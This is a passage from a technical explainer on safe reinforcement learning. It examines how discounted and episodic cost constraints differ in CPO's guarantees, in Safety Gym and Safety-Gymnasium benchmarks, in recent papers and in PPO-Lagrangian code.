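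For a designer who needs the full guarantee with $\gamma < 1$, Mestres and colleagues give a tightened constant. It replaces the allowance of $\delta/T$ per step with

$$\frac{\delta\,\gamma^{T-1}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

Multiplying this by the sum of the weights gives a discounted threshold of $\delta\,\gamma^{T-1}$. This is the same formula that reduced 25 to 0.00109, and it has the same drawback.

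The result is correct but uninformative at the experiments' settings. The humanoid's episodes last 10 seconds at 50 decisions per second, so $T$ is 500, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The factor $\kappa$ is then about 30, which gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation. The drone makes 1,000 decisions per episode with $\delta = 0.05$, and its bound is about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound rules anything out. Keeping the humanoid's shortfall to 0.01 would require a discount factor of about 0.9996. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved, and say they kept $\gamma$ below 1 because it worked better in practice.

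The program they ran also differs from the constraint in the proof. It collects segments of 24 or 32 steps, which can begin anywhere in an episode, and averages the discounted costs from all their steps. A violation near the end of an episode therefore counts about as much as one near the beginning. They also leave the discount weighting out of the policy gradient, and they list this omission as a source of bias. Both choices give late steps more influence than the discounted formula does, which may partly explain why the robots were safer than the bound guaranteed.

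#### Choosing the discount factor for medical treatment

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a policy on the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis. The policy recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its predictions are unreliable for patient states and treatments unlike those in the records, so one cost is 1 whenever the combination of state and treatment falls outside the recorded range. The aim is to stay inside that range through step $H$ with probability above $1 - \beta$.

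According to their lemma, keeping the discounted cost within $\beta$ achieves this if the discount factor is large enough and the horizon $H$ is short enough. Discounting makes the discounted sum smaller than the plain count of violations up to $H$, but the sum also includes violations after $H$, which make it larger. As the discount factor rises, the first effect shrinks and the second grows. They argue that the discounted sum eventually exceeds the plain count, so that limiting the sum also limits the count. They then take the largest discount factor that any policy needs, so that one value works for all policies. This step assumes that the policies' parameters lie in a closed and bounded set.

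The proof assumes that violations continue after $H$, which need not be true. A policy might leave the recorded range only at step $H$, with probability $p$. Its discounted cost is then $\gamma^H p$, which is below $p$ for every discount factor below 1, and no later violations add to it. If $p$ is slightly above $\beta$, the policy can satisfy the discounted constraint and still break the requirement. Assuming a closed and bounded set of policies does not help if the set contains a policy like this one. The same problem arises whenever the episode ends at $H$, and every hospital stay ends at some point. The lemma also does not specify a value for the discount factor. Yan and colleagues call the final step, from the learned model of the patient to the real patient, heuristic.

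The error is probably small in this application. The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour intervals, or about 18 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last step has a weight of 0.84, so a 5% limit on the discounted cost keeps the probability of leaving the recorded range below 6%. Over 1,000 steps, however, a policy certain to leave the range on the last step would meet the same limit, with a discounted cost of only 0.00004.

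## Constrained Policy Optimization: a safety guarantee about discounted cost

The bounds in the previous section apply to a fixed policy. During training, the policy changes after every batch of experience, and an update that raises reward can also push the cost over its budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has a proven limit on how far a single update can push the discounted cost over the budget.

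### How CPO updates the policy

CPO has to choose a new policy that keeps $J_\gamma \le d$ before the robot has tried it. In principle there is an exact formula for the change in cost when a policy $\pi$ gives way to a policy $\pi'$:

$$J_\gamma(\pi') - J_\gamma(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $A_C^{\pi}$ is the cost advantage under the old policy, and $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The change in cost is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, multiplied by the effective horizon.

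The formula needs states that only the new policy would visit, and there are no data on those yet. Achiam and colleagues therefore substitute the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ has just visited. The result is a surrogate, an approximation that the algorithm can compute from the data it has. The constraint on the next policy becomes

$$J_\gamma(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \;\le\; d.$$

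Suppose the current discounted cost is 9, the budget is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.995, so the effective horizon is 200 steps. A candidate policy with an average cost advantage of 0.004 has a predicted cost of $9 + 200 \times 0.004 = 9.8$, which is within the budget. With an average cost advantage of 0.006, the predicted cost is 10.2, which exceeds the budget, and the candidate is rejected.

The surrogate is accurate only for policies close to the current one. If the robot behaves very differently, it will reach different places, and cost advantages from the old places will predict its cost poorly. CPO therefore adds a trust region, a cap on how far one update may move the policy. It measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. The average divergence over visited states must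 be at most $\delta$. For a policy that draws a single motor command from a bell curve of fixed width, $\delta = 0.01$ allows the centre of the curve to move by about 0.14 standard deviations in every state.

CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward within these two limits. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact search, so the algorithm approximates reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic, which is reasonable for small steps. With one cost constraint, the simplified problem has a closed-form solution. The algorithm then tests the proposed step on the sampled data and shortens it until the estimates satisfy both limits.

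This also means CPO computes a new weight on cost at every update. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier starts each update from its previous value, so it can lag when the robot's behaviour changes quickly.

When no policy inside the trust region meets the budget, usually because an earlier update overshot, CPO sets reward aside, as described earlier, and takes a recovery step. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $b$ for the gradient of the cost and $H$ for the matrix that describes the divergence near the current policy. The recovery step is

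$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The recovery step moves the policy in the direction that lowers cost most for a given divergence, going as far as the trust region allows, and is then subject to the same shortening test. Under the linear approximation, one step can reduce cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$, so a policy that is over budget by more than this needs several recovery steps.

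### The worst case after an update

Proposition 2 in the paper gives the guarantee. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the update problem exactly, then

$$J_\gamma(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_s \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

As before, $d$ is the discounted budget, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\delta$ the size of the trust region. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy causes in any state. The proposition does not cover recovery steps, because they are taken when no policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint.

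For all their experiments Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, which gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.995}{0.005^2}\,\varepsilon \approx 5{,}600\,\varepsilon.$$

The experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" used budgets of at most 10. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so the guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.035.

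That condition is hard to meet. For the robot at the edge of a hazard zone in the first section, driving straight on has a cost advantage of 4 and turning away has one of −2, so the robot must currently drive straight on a third of the time. If an update raises that probability by ten percentage points, the expected advantage in this state is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.6$. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.6, and the permitted excess is about 3,400. The trust region does not rule out such a change, because it limits the average divergence, while $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst state.

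One of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is already in the surrogate, which adds up advantages over the effective horizon. The other comes from using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, where the new policy again acts slightly differently, and in the proof these differences can build up over the effective horizon.

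At the experiments' settings, the bound in this second step of the proof is looser than necessary. A divergence of 0.01 means that the old and new policies' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most about 7 percentage points on average. The proof then bounds the distance between the old and new state distributions by 28, on a scale where two distributions with no states in common are 2 apart. Replacing 28 with 2 reduces the permitted excess from $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$ to $400\,\varepsilon$ without using the trust region. The trust region would improve on that only if $\delta$ were below about 0.00005, about 200 times smaller than in the experiments. Even $400\,\varepsilon$ is 240 in the hazard example, still more than any policy can incur.

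Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that subtracts the worst-case error from the available budget, which would guarantee that every new policy satisfies the constraint. They reject it because, for discount factors near 1, it penalizes policy changes so heavily that the steps might be very small. With one unit of budget to spare and $\varepsilon = 1$, it would allow a divergence of only about $3\times10^{-10}$. They use a trust region instead, which permits useful steps but gives only a loose guarantee.

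A larger discount factor would bring the constraint closer to the episodic cost, but the guarantee would get worse:

| Discount factor | Permitted excess at δ = 0.01 | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 ε | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 ε | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 ε | 200 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 ε | 1,000 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.995 to 0.999 increases the permitted excess 25-fold but the largest possible cost only fivefold. $\varepsilon$ also tends to grow, because the cost advantages include more of the future. Keeping the same bound at the same $\varepsilon$ would require a trust region about 630 times smaller and parameter steps about 25 times smaller. This is one reason later work derived average-cost versions of CPO.

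*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts the method to limit the probability that an episode's discounted cost exceeds a threshold. Tangri and Calliess give the cost its own discount factor and note that their bound also loosens as this factor approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks too. A separate factor would let a designer tighten the guarantee by discounting costs more heavily, but the constraint would then cover even less of the episode. For example, a factor of 0.9 gives a fairly tight bound but an effective horizon of only ten steps.

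Both proofs also leave out estimation error. Tangri and Calliess point out that CPO's bound treats the cost advantages and the current policy's expected cost as known, whereas the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes. The guarantee for the implemented algorithm is therefore weaker than the proven bound.

### The 2017 experiments

Because the bound is so loose, the case for CPO rests mainly on its experimental results. Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle of radius 10 or 15, but is unsafe whenever it is more than 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre line. The best safe route therefore follows only part of the circle and cuts straight across the rest. In the Gather task, the point mass or the ant earns reward for collecting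 apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches.

The discount factor was always 0.995, but the length of a rollout, the recorded run from start to finish, varied from 15 to 1,000 steps, so the gap between the discounted and undiscounted criteria varied too. The last two columns below convert each discounted budget into an undiscounted sum over a full-length rollout, assuming a cost of at most 1 per step. The first is for cost spread evenly over the rollout, and the second is for cost incurred as late as possible.

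| Task | Steps | Discounted budget | Plain sum, evenly spread | Plain sum, as late as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5.6–5.8 | 6.3–6.8 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 27 | 95 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 427 |

In Point-Gather, the discounted and undiscounted criteria are nearly the same. Under either, the budget allows about one bomb per ten episodes, no matter when in an episode the robot touches it. In Humanoid-Circle, the criteria differ about fivefold if costs are spread evenly, so a discounted budget of 10 corresponds to about 50 unsafe steps. That figure is more plausible than the 427 in the last column, because a robot that keeps running laps probably crosses the boundary at fairly regular intervals.

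In most of the main runs, the algorithm constrained a stricter cost than the count of unsafe steps. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass and 20 for the other robots). They added this probability to the cost at each step, so approaching an unsafe state also raised the cost. They gave it a much smaller weight in Ant-Gather and left it out of Point-Gather because the episodes are so short. If the predictions were perfect, one isolated unsafe step of the humanoid would add about 21 to the total cost: 1 for the step itself and 1 for each of the 20 steps before it. The budget of 10 therefore allows far fewer than 50 isolated unsafe steps.

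CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. The main comparison method, which used a Lagrange multiplier with the same trust region updates, usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle it stayed within the limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks kept the robot within the limit but could reduce its reward substantially.

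Achiam and colleagues also ran CPO on the two ant tasks without the predicted danger in the constraint, and compared the results on the original cost. The prediction corrected almost all of CPO's overshoot, but CPO came close to the limit even without it. So in these tasks the approximations caused far smaller violations than the worst-case formula allows. On the harder tasks in Safety Gym, CPO broke its constraint in nearly every environment. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) attributes this to approximation errors in the surrogate.

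### Shortening the view of the cost advantage

The experiments depended on one further setting, which shortens how far ahead the algorithm looks when it estimates cost advantages. CPO uses generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which blends observed costs with the critic's predictions. At each step, the method first computes how much worse things turned out than the critic predicted:

$$e_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t).$$

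If the critic predicted a future cost of 3, and the robot then takes a safe step into a state with a predicted cost of 5, $e_t$ is about 2. The estimated advantage of the action at step $t$ adds up this error and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\,\lambda_{\text{GAE}})^l\, e_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. At 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, and the estimate is the discounted cost that followed the action minus the cost the critic had predicted. This estimate depends little on the critic but varies a lot by chance. At 0, the estimate uses one observed cost and the critic's predictions for the rest, so it is less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

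Achiam and colleagues set the parameter to 0.95 for rewards. For costs, they used 1 with the point mass, where the choice made no difference, and 0.5 with the ant and the humanoid. They had tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and 0.92 worked nearly as well as 0.5. At 0.5 the weights halve with every step, so the estimate draws on about two steps of observed costs, compared with about 12 steps at 0.92 and 200 at 1.

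Their reason was that a value of 1 led to "substantial overestimates of the constraint gradient magnitude", and the algorithm then took unsafe steps. They don't explain the mechanism, but noise is a likely cause, since random errors in a gradient tend to make it longer. A gradient that is too long makes every correction look more effective than it is, so when the robot is over budget, CPO makes too small a correction.

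The choice of $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ does not change the criterion. The critic still predicts discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.995$, and if it were perfect, every value of $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ would give the same advantage on average. With an imperfect critic and a low $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, linking an action to a violation 100 steps later depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. The humanoid's 1,000-step task had the widest gap between the discounted and undiscounted criteria and also relied most heavily on the critic for distant costs.

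### Whether the plotted costs are discounted

It is unclear from the paper whether its graphs show discounted or undiscounted cost. Achiam and colleagues define a "constraint return" as a discounted sum and label the plotted values as returns, so by their definition the graphs should show discounted cost. But they never state how they computed the values, and researchers often use "return" for a plain sum when reporting results. Achiam's 2021 thesis reprints the graphs, again without stating the criterion, although its chapter on Safety Gym states that the costs there are undiscounted. The README for the code that Achiam, Held and colleagues released does not specify the criterion either, but a reader could check the program's logging routines.

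If CPO had held the discounted cost at 10 while the graphs showed plain sums, the humanoid's curve should have levelled off near 50, assuming evenly spread costs. Achiam and colleagues report that CPO drove the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. This suggests that the constraint and the graphs used the same criterion, though both could have been plain sums if the program departed from the formulas. The point-mass results don't help distinguish the criteria, which differ there by only 4% to 17% for evenly spread costs. The graphs are therefore good evidence that CPO controlled the quantity it was given, but they leave the humanoid's total cost per episode uncertain by a factor of five.

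## Safety Gym: a benchmark that counts every unsafe step equally

Safety Gym's criterion is explicit, unlike the one behind CPO's 2017 graphs. Ray and colleagues use "the finite horizon undiscounted return and cumulative cost formulations", so an unsafe step at the end of an episode counts as much as one at the start. Several later papers use the same cost budget of 25 and report costs the same way, but write the constraint as a discounted sum.

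### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks for each robot are reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted one of several buttons, and pushing a box to a goal. After each success, a new goal or button appears and the episode continues.

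Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is for debugging. Level 1 adds some unsafe elements and level 2 adds many more. Together, levels 1 and 2 provide 18 environments for testing safety. Besides hazard zones, the robot may have to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called "gremlins".

The benchmark combines all unsafe events into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step. A step on which the robot hits a gremlin inside a hazard zone has a cost of 1, and so does a step on which it only clips the edge of a zone. Thirty steps inside one zone have the same total cost as thirty separate one-step visits.

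The environments output only the cost of each step. The user decides how to add up the costs and where to set the limit. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues summed the costs of each 1,000-step episode without discounting and set the limit at 25.

This design probably spreads violations fairly evenly across an episode, because the robot repeats the same kind of trip on the same floor, so step 800 is much like step 100. If so, the discounted and undiscounted criteria would rank policies similarly. Confirming this would require data on when violations happen, which the benchmark's metrics don't record.

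### Three undiscounted metrics

Ray and colleagues track three numbers during training. The first two are the average episodic return, meaning the plain sum of rewards, and the average episodic cost. The third is the cost rate, which covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}.$$

The cost rate is meant to show how unsafe training was, even if the final policy is safe. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the target cost rate is $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. A run that meets this target exactly still contains 250,000 unsafe steps for Point and Car, which train for 10 million steps, and 2.5 million for Doggo, which trains for 100 million.

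The paper's best argument for counting every unsafe step equally is its reason for choosing the cost rate as a measure. Ray and colleagues reason that equal sums of costs usually mean equal amounts of risk, so they count all costs, not just those above the budget. They divide the total by the number of steps so that runs of different lengths can be compared, and they acknowledge that the result hides instability. A run that alternates between episodes with 0 and 50 unsafe steps has the same cost rate as one with 25 in every episode.

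The cost rate differs from the average cost defined in the first section because it averages over all the policies used during training, and because the robot restarts every 1,000 steps. The earlier robot that needs 30 steps to leave a hazard zone has an average cost of zero, but if it did this in every training episode, its cost rate would be 0.03, which is over the target.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that stays within it. Among agents within the budget, one beats another if it is better on either return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

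### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

The benchmark compares five algorithms. Two of them, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), optimize only the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier for the cost, and the fifth algorithm is CPO.

Because the environments differ so much in difficulty, Ray and colleagues divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO. For violations they compare only the excess over 25. If PPO incurs a cost of 125 in some environment, its excess is 100, and an algorithm that incurs 84 there has a normalized violation of 0.59. The averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each, are:

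| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods kept roughly to the budget but lost most of the reward. Their small remaining violations may be mostly noise, since a run below the budget of 25 counts as zero violation and cannot offset a run above it. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the budget by more than half as much as PPO did. The ranking rule therefore places CPO below both Lagrangian methods, despite its higher return.

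The averages combine very different results for different robots. CPO's violation was about 0.35 with Point and 0.36 with Car, but 1.065 with Doggo, slightly worse than PPO, which ignores cost. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget with Doggo, but their returns were 0.0 and 0.054. Unconstrained algorithms taught Doggo to walk and reach goals, but no constrained algorithm taught it to do so safely.

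The result contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO stayed close to its limit. Ray and colleagues write that approximation errors appear to be responsible, and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. That is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate those errors, and they also left out the danger predictor that reduced CPO's overshoot in 2017.

The cost criterion is another possible explanation, because CPO's theory concerns discounted cost. If the program had held the discounted cost at 25, it would have allowed about 250 evenly spread unsafe steps per episode and would have appeared very unsafe in the results. The benchmark's successor offers some evidence on this.

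### Safety-Gymnasium: discounted constraint, undiscounted tables

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer simulation software and added robots, camera input and tasks with several agents. It also added tasks in which a walking, hopping or swimming robot earns more reward for moving faster but must obey a speed limit. An accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms.

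Their problem statement, unlike that of Ray and colleagues, defines the cost as an infinite discounted sum, which must stay below a threshold. The algorithm settings include a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25.

The results, however, must be undiscounted episode totals. In the humanoid speed task, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 959.76. The cost in these tasks is 1 on each step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026, *SGPC*), so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted total cannot exceed 100.

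The limit of 25 in Ji and colleagues' tables is clearly a limit on episodic cost, like the one in Safety Gym, although read literally it applies to discounted cost. A discounted limit of 25 would hardly constrain anything in these experiments. The highest episodic cost of any constrained algorithm in the single-agent tasks is 163, which is a discounted cost of about 16 if the violations are spread evenly. Every constrained algorithm would then pass in every single-agent task, and PPO, which ignores cost, would pass in at least 28 of the 40 navigation tasks. But Ji and colleagues count CPO's episodic cost of 27.44 on a goal-reaching task as a violation, even though its discounted cost would be under 3.

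### Did the criterion cause CPO's violations?

OpenAI released its version of CPO in a package called Safety Starter Agents. Checking that code would show directly whether it compares the discounted or the undiscounted cost with the budget. Ji and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because they ran OpenAI's code alongside their own version on ten of their tasks.

The speed tasks are the most informative. In five of the six, unconstrained PPO exceeds the speed limit on more than 500 steps per episode, so the agent has a strong incentive to use up whatever the constraint allows. If the limit of 25 applied to discounted cost with $\gamma = 0.99$, CPO should have ended up near 250 unsafe steps per episode. Its costs with the OpenAI code, converted from multiples of the limit, were about 23, 28, 23, 5 and 46 in those five tasks, and 28 in the sixth. Three of the first five are very close to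 25, which would be odd if the code were controlling a discounted cost.

The original benchmark's results support the same conclusion. In the graphs for the six Point environments, the labels on the cost axis stop at 250 in one and at 60 to 150 in the others. A discounted limit of 25 would therefore have had little or no effect on an unconstrained agent, and CPO would have behaved much like TRPO. But CPO's normalized violation with Point was 0.353, compared with 0.975 for TRPO.

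The OpenAI code thus probably compared something close to the episodic cost with the budget. This inference assumes a discount factor of about 0.99. At 0.999, a discounted limit of 25 corresponds to about 40 evenly spread unsafe steps, which is too close to 25 to determine from these results whether the limit applied to the discounted or the episodic cost.

Even if the comparison uses an episodic cost, discounting could still cause errors elsewhere in the algorithm. CPO predicts how an update will change the cost by multiplying the average cost advantage by the effective horizon, which is 100 steps here. If violations are evenly spread, the corresponding multiplier for a 1,000-step episode is 1,000. A program that added the unscaled prediction to an episodic cost would therefore account for only a tenth of the change.

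Suppose the robot's episodic cost is 20 and an update would raise it by 30. The program would predict a rise of only 3, to 23, and accept the update, and the robot's cost would end up at 50. The same mistake can also make the robot more cautious. If its cost is 50 and one update could bring it down to the budget of 25, the program would predict a reduction of only 2.5. It would find no nearby policy predicted to meet the budget and switch to recovery steps. The mismatch could therefore raise or lower the cost, depending on how the program scales its prediction.

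The number of unsafe steps CPO takes depends on its implementation. On the four navigation tasks in the comparison, Ji and colleagues' version incurred 27 to 44 unsafe steps per episode, while OpenAI's incurred 50 to 91. Ji and colleagues don't identify which difference between the programs was responsible.

The 2019 benchmark compares complete algorithms that differ in many ways at once. It shows that this version of CPO exceeded the episodic cost budget, but not how much approximation errors, the missing danger predictor and discounting each contributed. Isolating the effect of discounting would require running the same CPO program twice and changing only how it adds up costs.

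### The same mixture in 2026

Three papers from 2026 show that mixing discounted and undiscounted costs is still common. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes a Lagrangian method that adds a correction when the policy is over budget. The correction depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy, so that the algorithm returns to the budget quickly without overshooting. The paper defines the constraint on discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99, but measures violations by subtracting the limit of 25 from the average undiscounted episode cost.

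Which method ranks higher depends on whether the limit applies to episodic or discounted cost. In the task where Car has to reach goals, CSPO has a return of 27.11 and a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian has a slightly higher return, 27.70, but its cost is 26.8, so Belouadah and colleagues exclude it when they mark the best result. If violations are spread evenly over the episode, the discounted costs are about 2.4 and 2.7, so both methods easily satisfy the constraint as written and PPO-Lagrangian would be ahead.

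Liu and colleagues use an off-policy method. When the cost critic predicts that an action will break the limit, the method tries small random changes to that action and trains the policy towards one with a lower predicted cost. The constraint compares the critic's discounted prediction directly with the limit. They test the trained policies in 500 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and compare the mean cost with the same limit, which is 25 by default and 15 or 5 in stricter tests.

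With the limit set to 25, SAC-SGPC, one of the method's two versions, has mean costs between 0 and 14.4 across eight tasks, far below the roughly 250 that the printed constraint would permit. The low costs are a good result, but the formula doesn't explain them. Either the method is much more conservative than its constraint requires, or the code treats the limit differently from the printed formula.

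*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cost budget with a safety margin, a number that is negative when the robot is in a failure state. The method learns how low the margin will fall under the current policy and uses this to cap the value the robot can gain from reward. A discounted cost constraint appears only in the paper's background section and in the methods it compares against, for which it sets the permitted cost to zero.

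| Paper | Constraint in the problem statement | Cost in the results | Budget | Conversion in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Discounted | Episodic | 25 | None |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Discounted | Episodic | 25 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Discounted | Episodic | 25, 15 and 5 | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Discounted in the background; safety margin in their own method | Episodic | 0 | Not needed |

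Only the last row avoids the conversion problem, because its budget is zero. In the eight tasks that Rao and colleagues take from Safety-Gymnasium, their method's mean episodic cost is at most 0.02. Because each step's cost is 0 or 1, at most about 2% of the test episodes contained an unsafe step.

In the other three rows, the 25 in the formula is ambiguous. It may be shorthand for Safety Gym's episodic budget, as the results of Ji and colleagues suggest. But implementing the formula exactly as printed, with a discounted cost and a limit of 25, gives a constraint about ten times looser than the one in the results table.

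### Reading a cost of 24 against a budget of 25

CSPO's cost of 24.0 means that the robot was unsafe on about 24 of every 1,000 steps in the tested environment. CSPO meets the episodic budget on average. The cost does not indicate when in the episode the unsafe steps occur, which matters whenever the robot runs for a different length of time.

Three hypothetical policies each have exactly 24 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. The first is unsafe only at the start, for example because it has to leave a hazard zone. The second spreads its violations evenly. The third drifts above a speed limit at step 976 and stays above it.

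| Unsafe steps | Discounted cost at γ = 0.99 | Unsafe steps in a 500-step run | Unsafe steps in a 2,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 | 21.4 | 24 | 24 |
| Evenly spread | 2.4 | 12 | 48 |
| From step 976 on | 0.001 | 0 | 1,024 |

All three would appear in a results table as 24. The even pattern is the most plausible for the navigation tasks. It is less certain for tasks where the robot's condition changes over time, and a 1,000-step test cannot reveal a problem that first appears at step 1,500.

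The mean also hides differences between episodes. Liu and colleagues report a cost of 24.1 with a standard deviation of 22.0 for TD3-Lagrangian, one of their comparison methods, on the task where Point has to reach goals. If every episode had stayed within the budget of 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 4.7, so some episodes must have gone over the budget.

The final cost also does not show how safe the training was. CSPO's final cost of 24.0 comes from the last 100 rounds of training, and the same runs averaged about 117 violations each. The cost rate would add the total number of unsafe steps during training, but like the final cost, it leaves out when they occurred within an episode. A graph of the average cost at each step of the episode would show this timing, and readers could use it to calculate the discounted cost for any discount factor.

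## PPO-Lagrangian: undiscounted cost sets the penalty, discounted cost steers the policy

PPO-Lagrangian, which roughly met the budget in Safety Gym, raises or lowers its penalty according to the undiscounted number of unsafe steps per episode, the same number reported in the results. But it uses discounted cost to determine which actions to penalize. It therefore still penalizes a violation at the end of an episode, but can fail to penalize an early decision that causes harm hundreds of steps later.

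### Where a discount factor can enter

A safe reinforcement learning algorithm can discount in three places. The cost critic can discount future costs when it predicts them. The policy update can give less weight to steps late in the episode. Finally, the algorithm can compare the budget with a discounted sum of costs instead of a plain sum.

If the aim is to control the discounted cost, theory calls for the same discount factor in all three. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy network. The direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the discounted cost fastest is the gradient

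$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, A_C(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The last factor is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. The cost advantage $A_C$ already includes the critic's discounting. The extra weight $\gamma^t$ appears because an action at step 700 can only affect costs from step 700 onwards, which barely change a discounted total that starts at step 0.

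Programmers usually leave this extra weight out. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, list several widely used implementations that discount in the critic but give every step the same weight in the policy update. PPO-Lagrangian departs from the discounted theory in one more place, the comparison with the budget:

| Place | Theory for discounted cost | PPO-Lagrangian in practice |
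|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Discounts at γ | Discounts at γ, often 0.99 |
| Weight of step t in the policy update | γ to the power t | 1 |
| Total compared with the budget | Discounted cost | Episodic cost |

### One update, step by step

The code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows where each choice takes effect. Suppose one batch of experience contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

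OmniSafe adds up the raw costs without discounting and logs the sum as the episode's cost when the episode ends. If the batch ends in the middle of an episode, OmniSafe still uses those steps to train the policy but leaves their costs out of the logged total.

The program also computes a cost advantage for every step, using generalized advantage estimation as CPO does, and this calculation discounts future costs. OmniSafe multiplies the critic's prediction for the next state by $\gamma$, which is the same for reward and cost, and trains the cost critic on discounted targets.

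The end of an episode creates another small mismatch. If the robot runs out of time at step 1,000, the program adds the critic's prediction for the final state, as though the robot would continue. Heading for a hazard zone at step 999 therefore raises the cost advantage, even though the episode's total will never include the violation. This makes the robot slightly more careful near the end than the episodic cost requires.

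The program then averages the logged episode costs and uses that average to update the Lagrange multiplier before it updates the policy. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the update rule from the first section, and the code uses this average as the cost in that rule.

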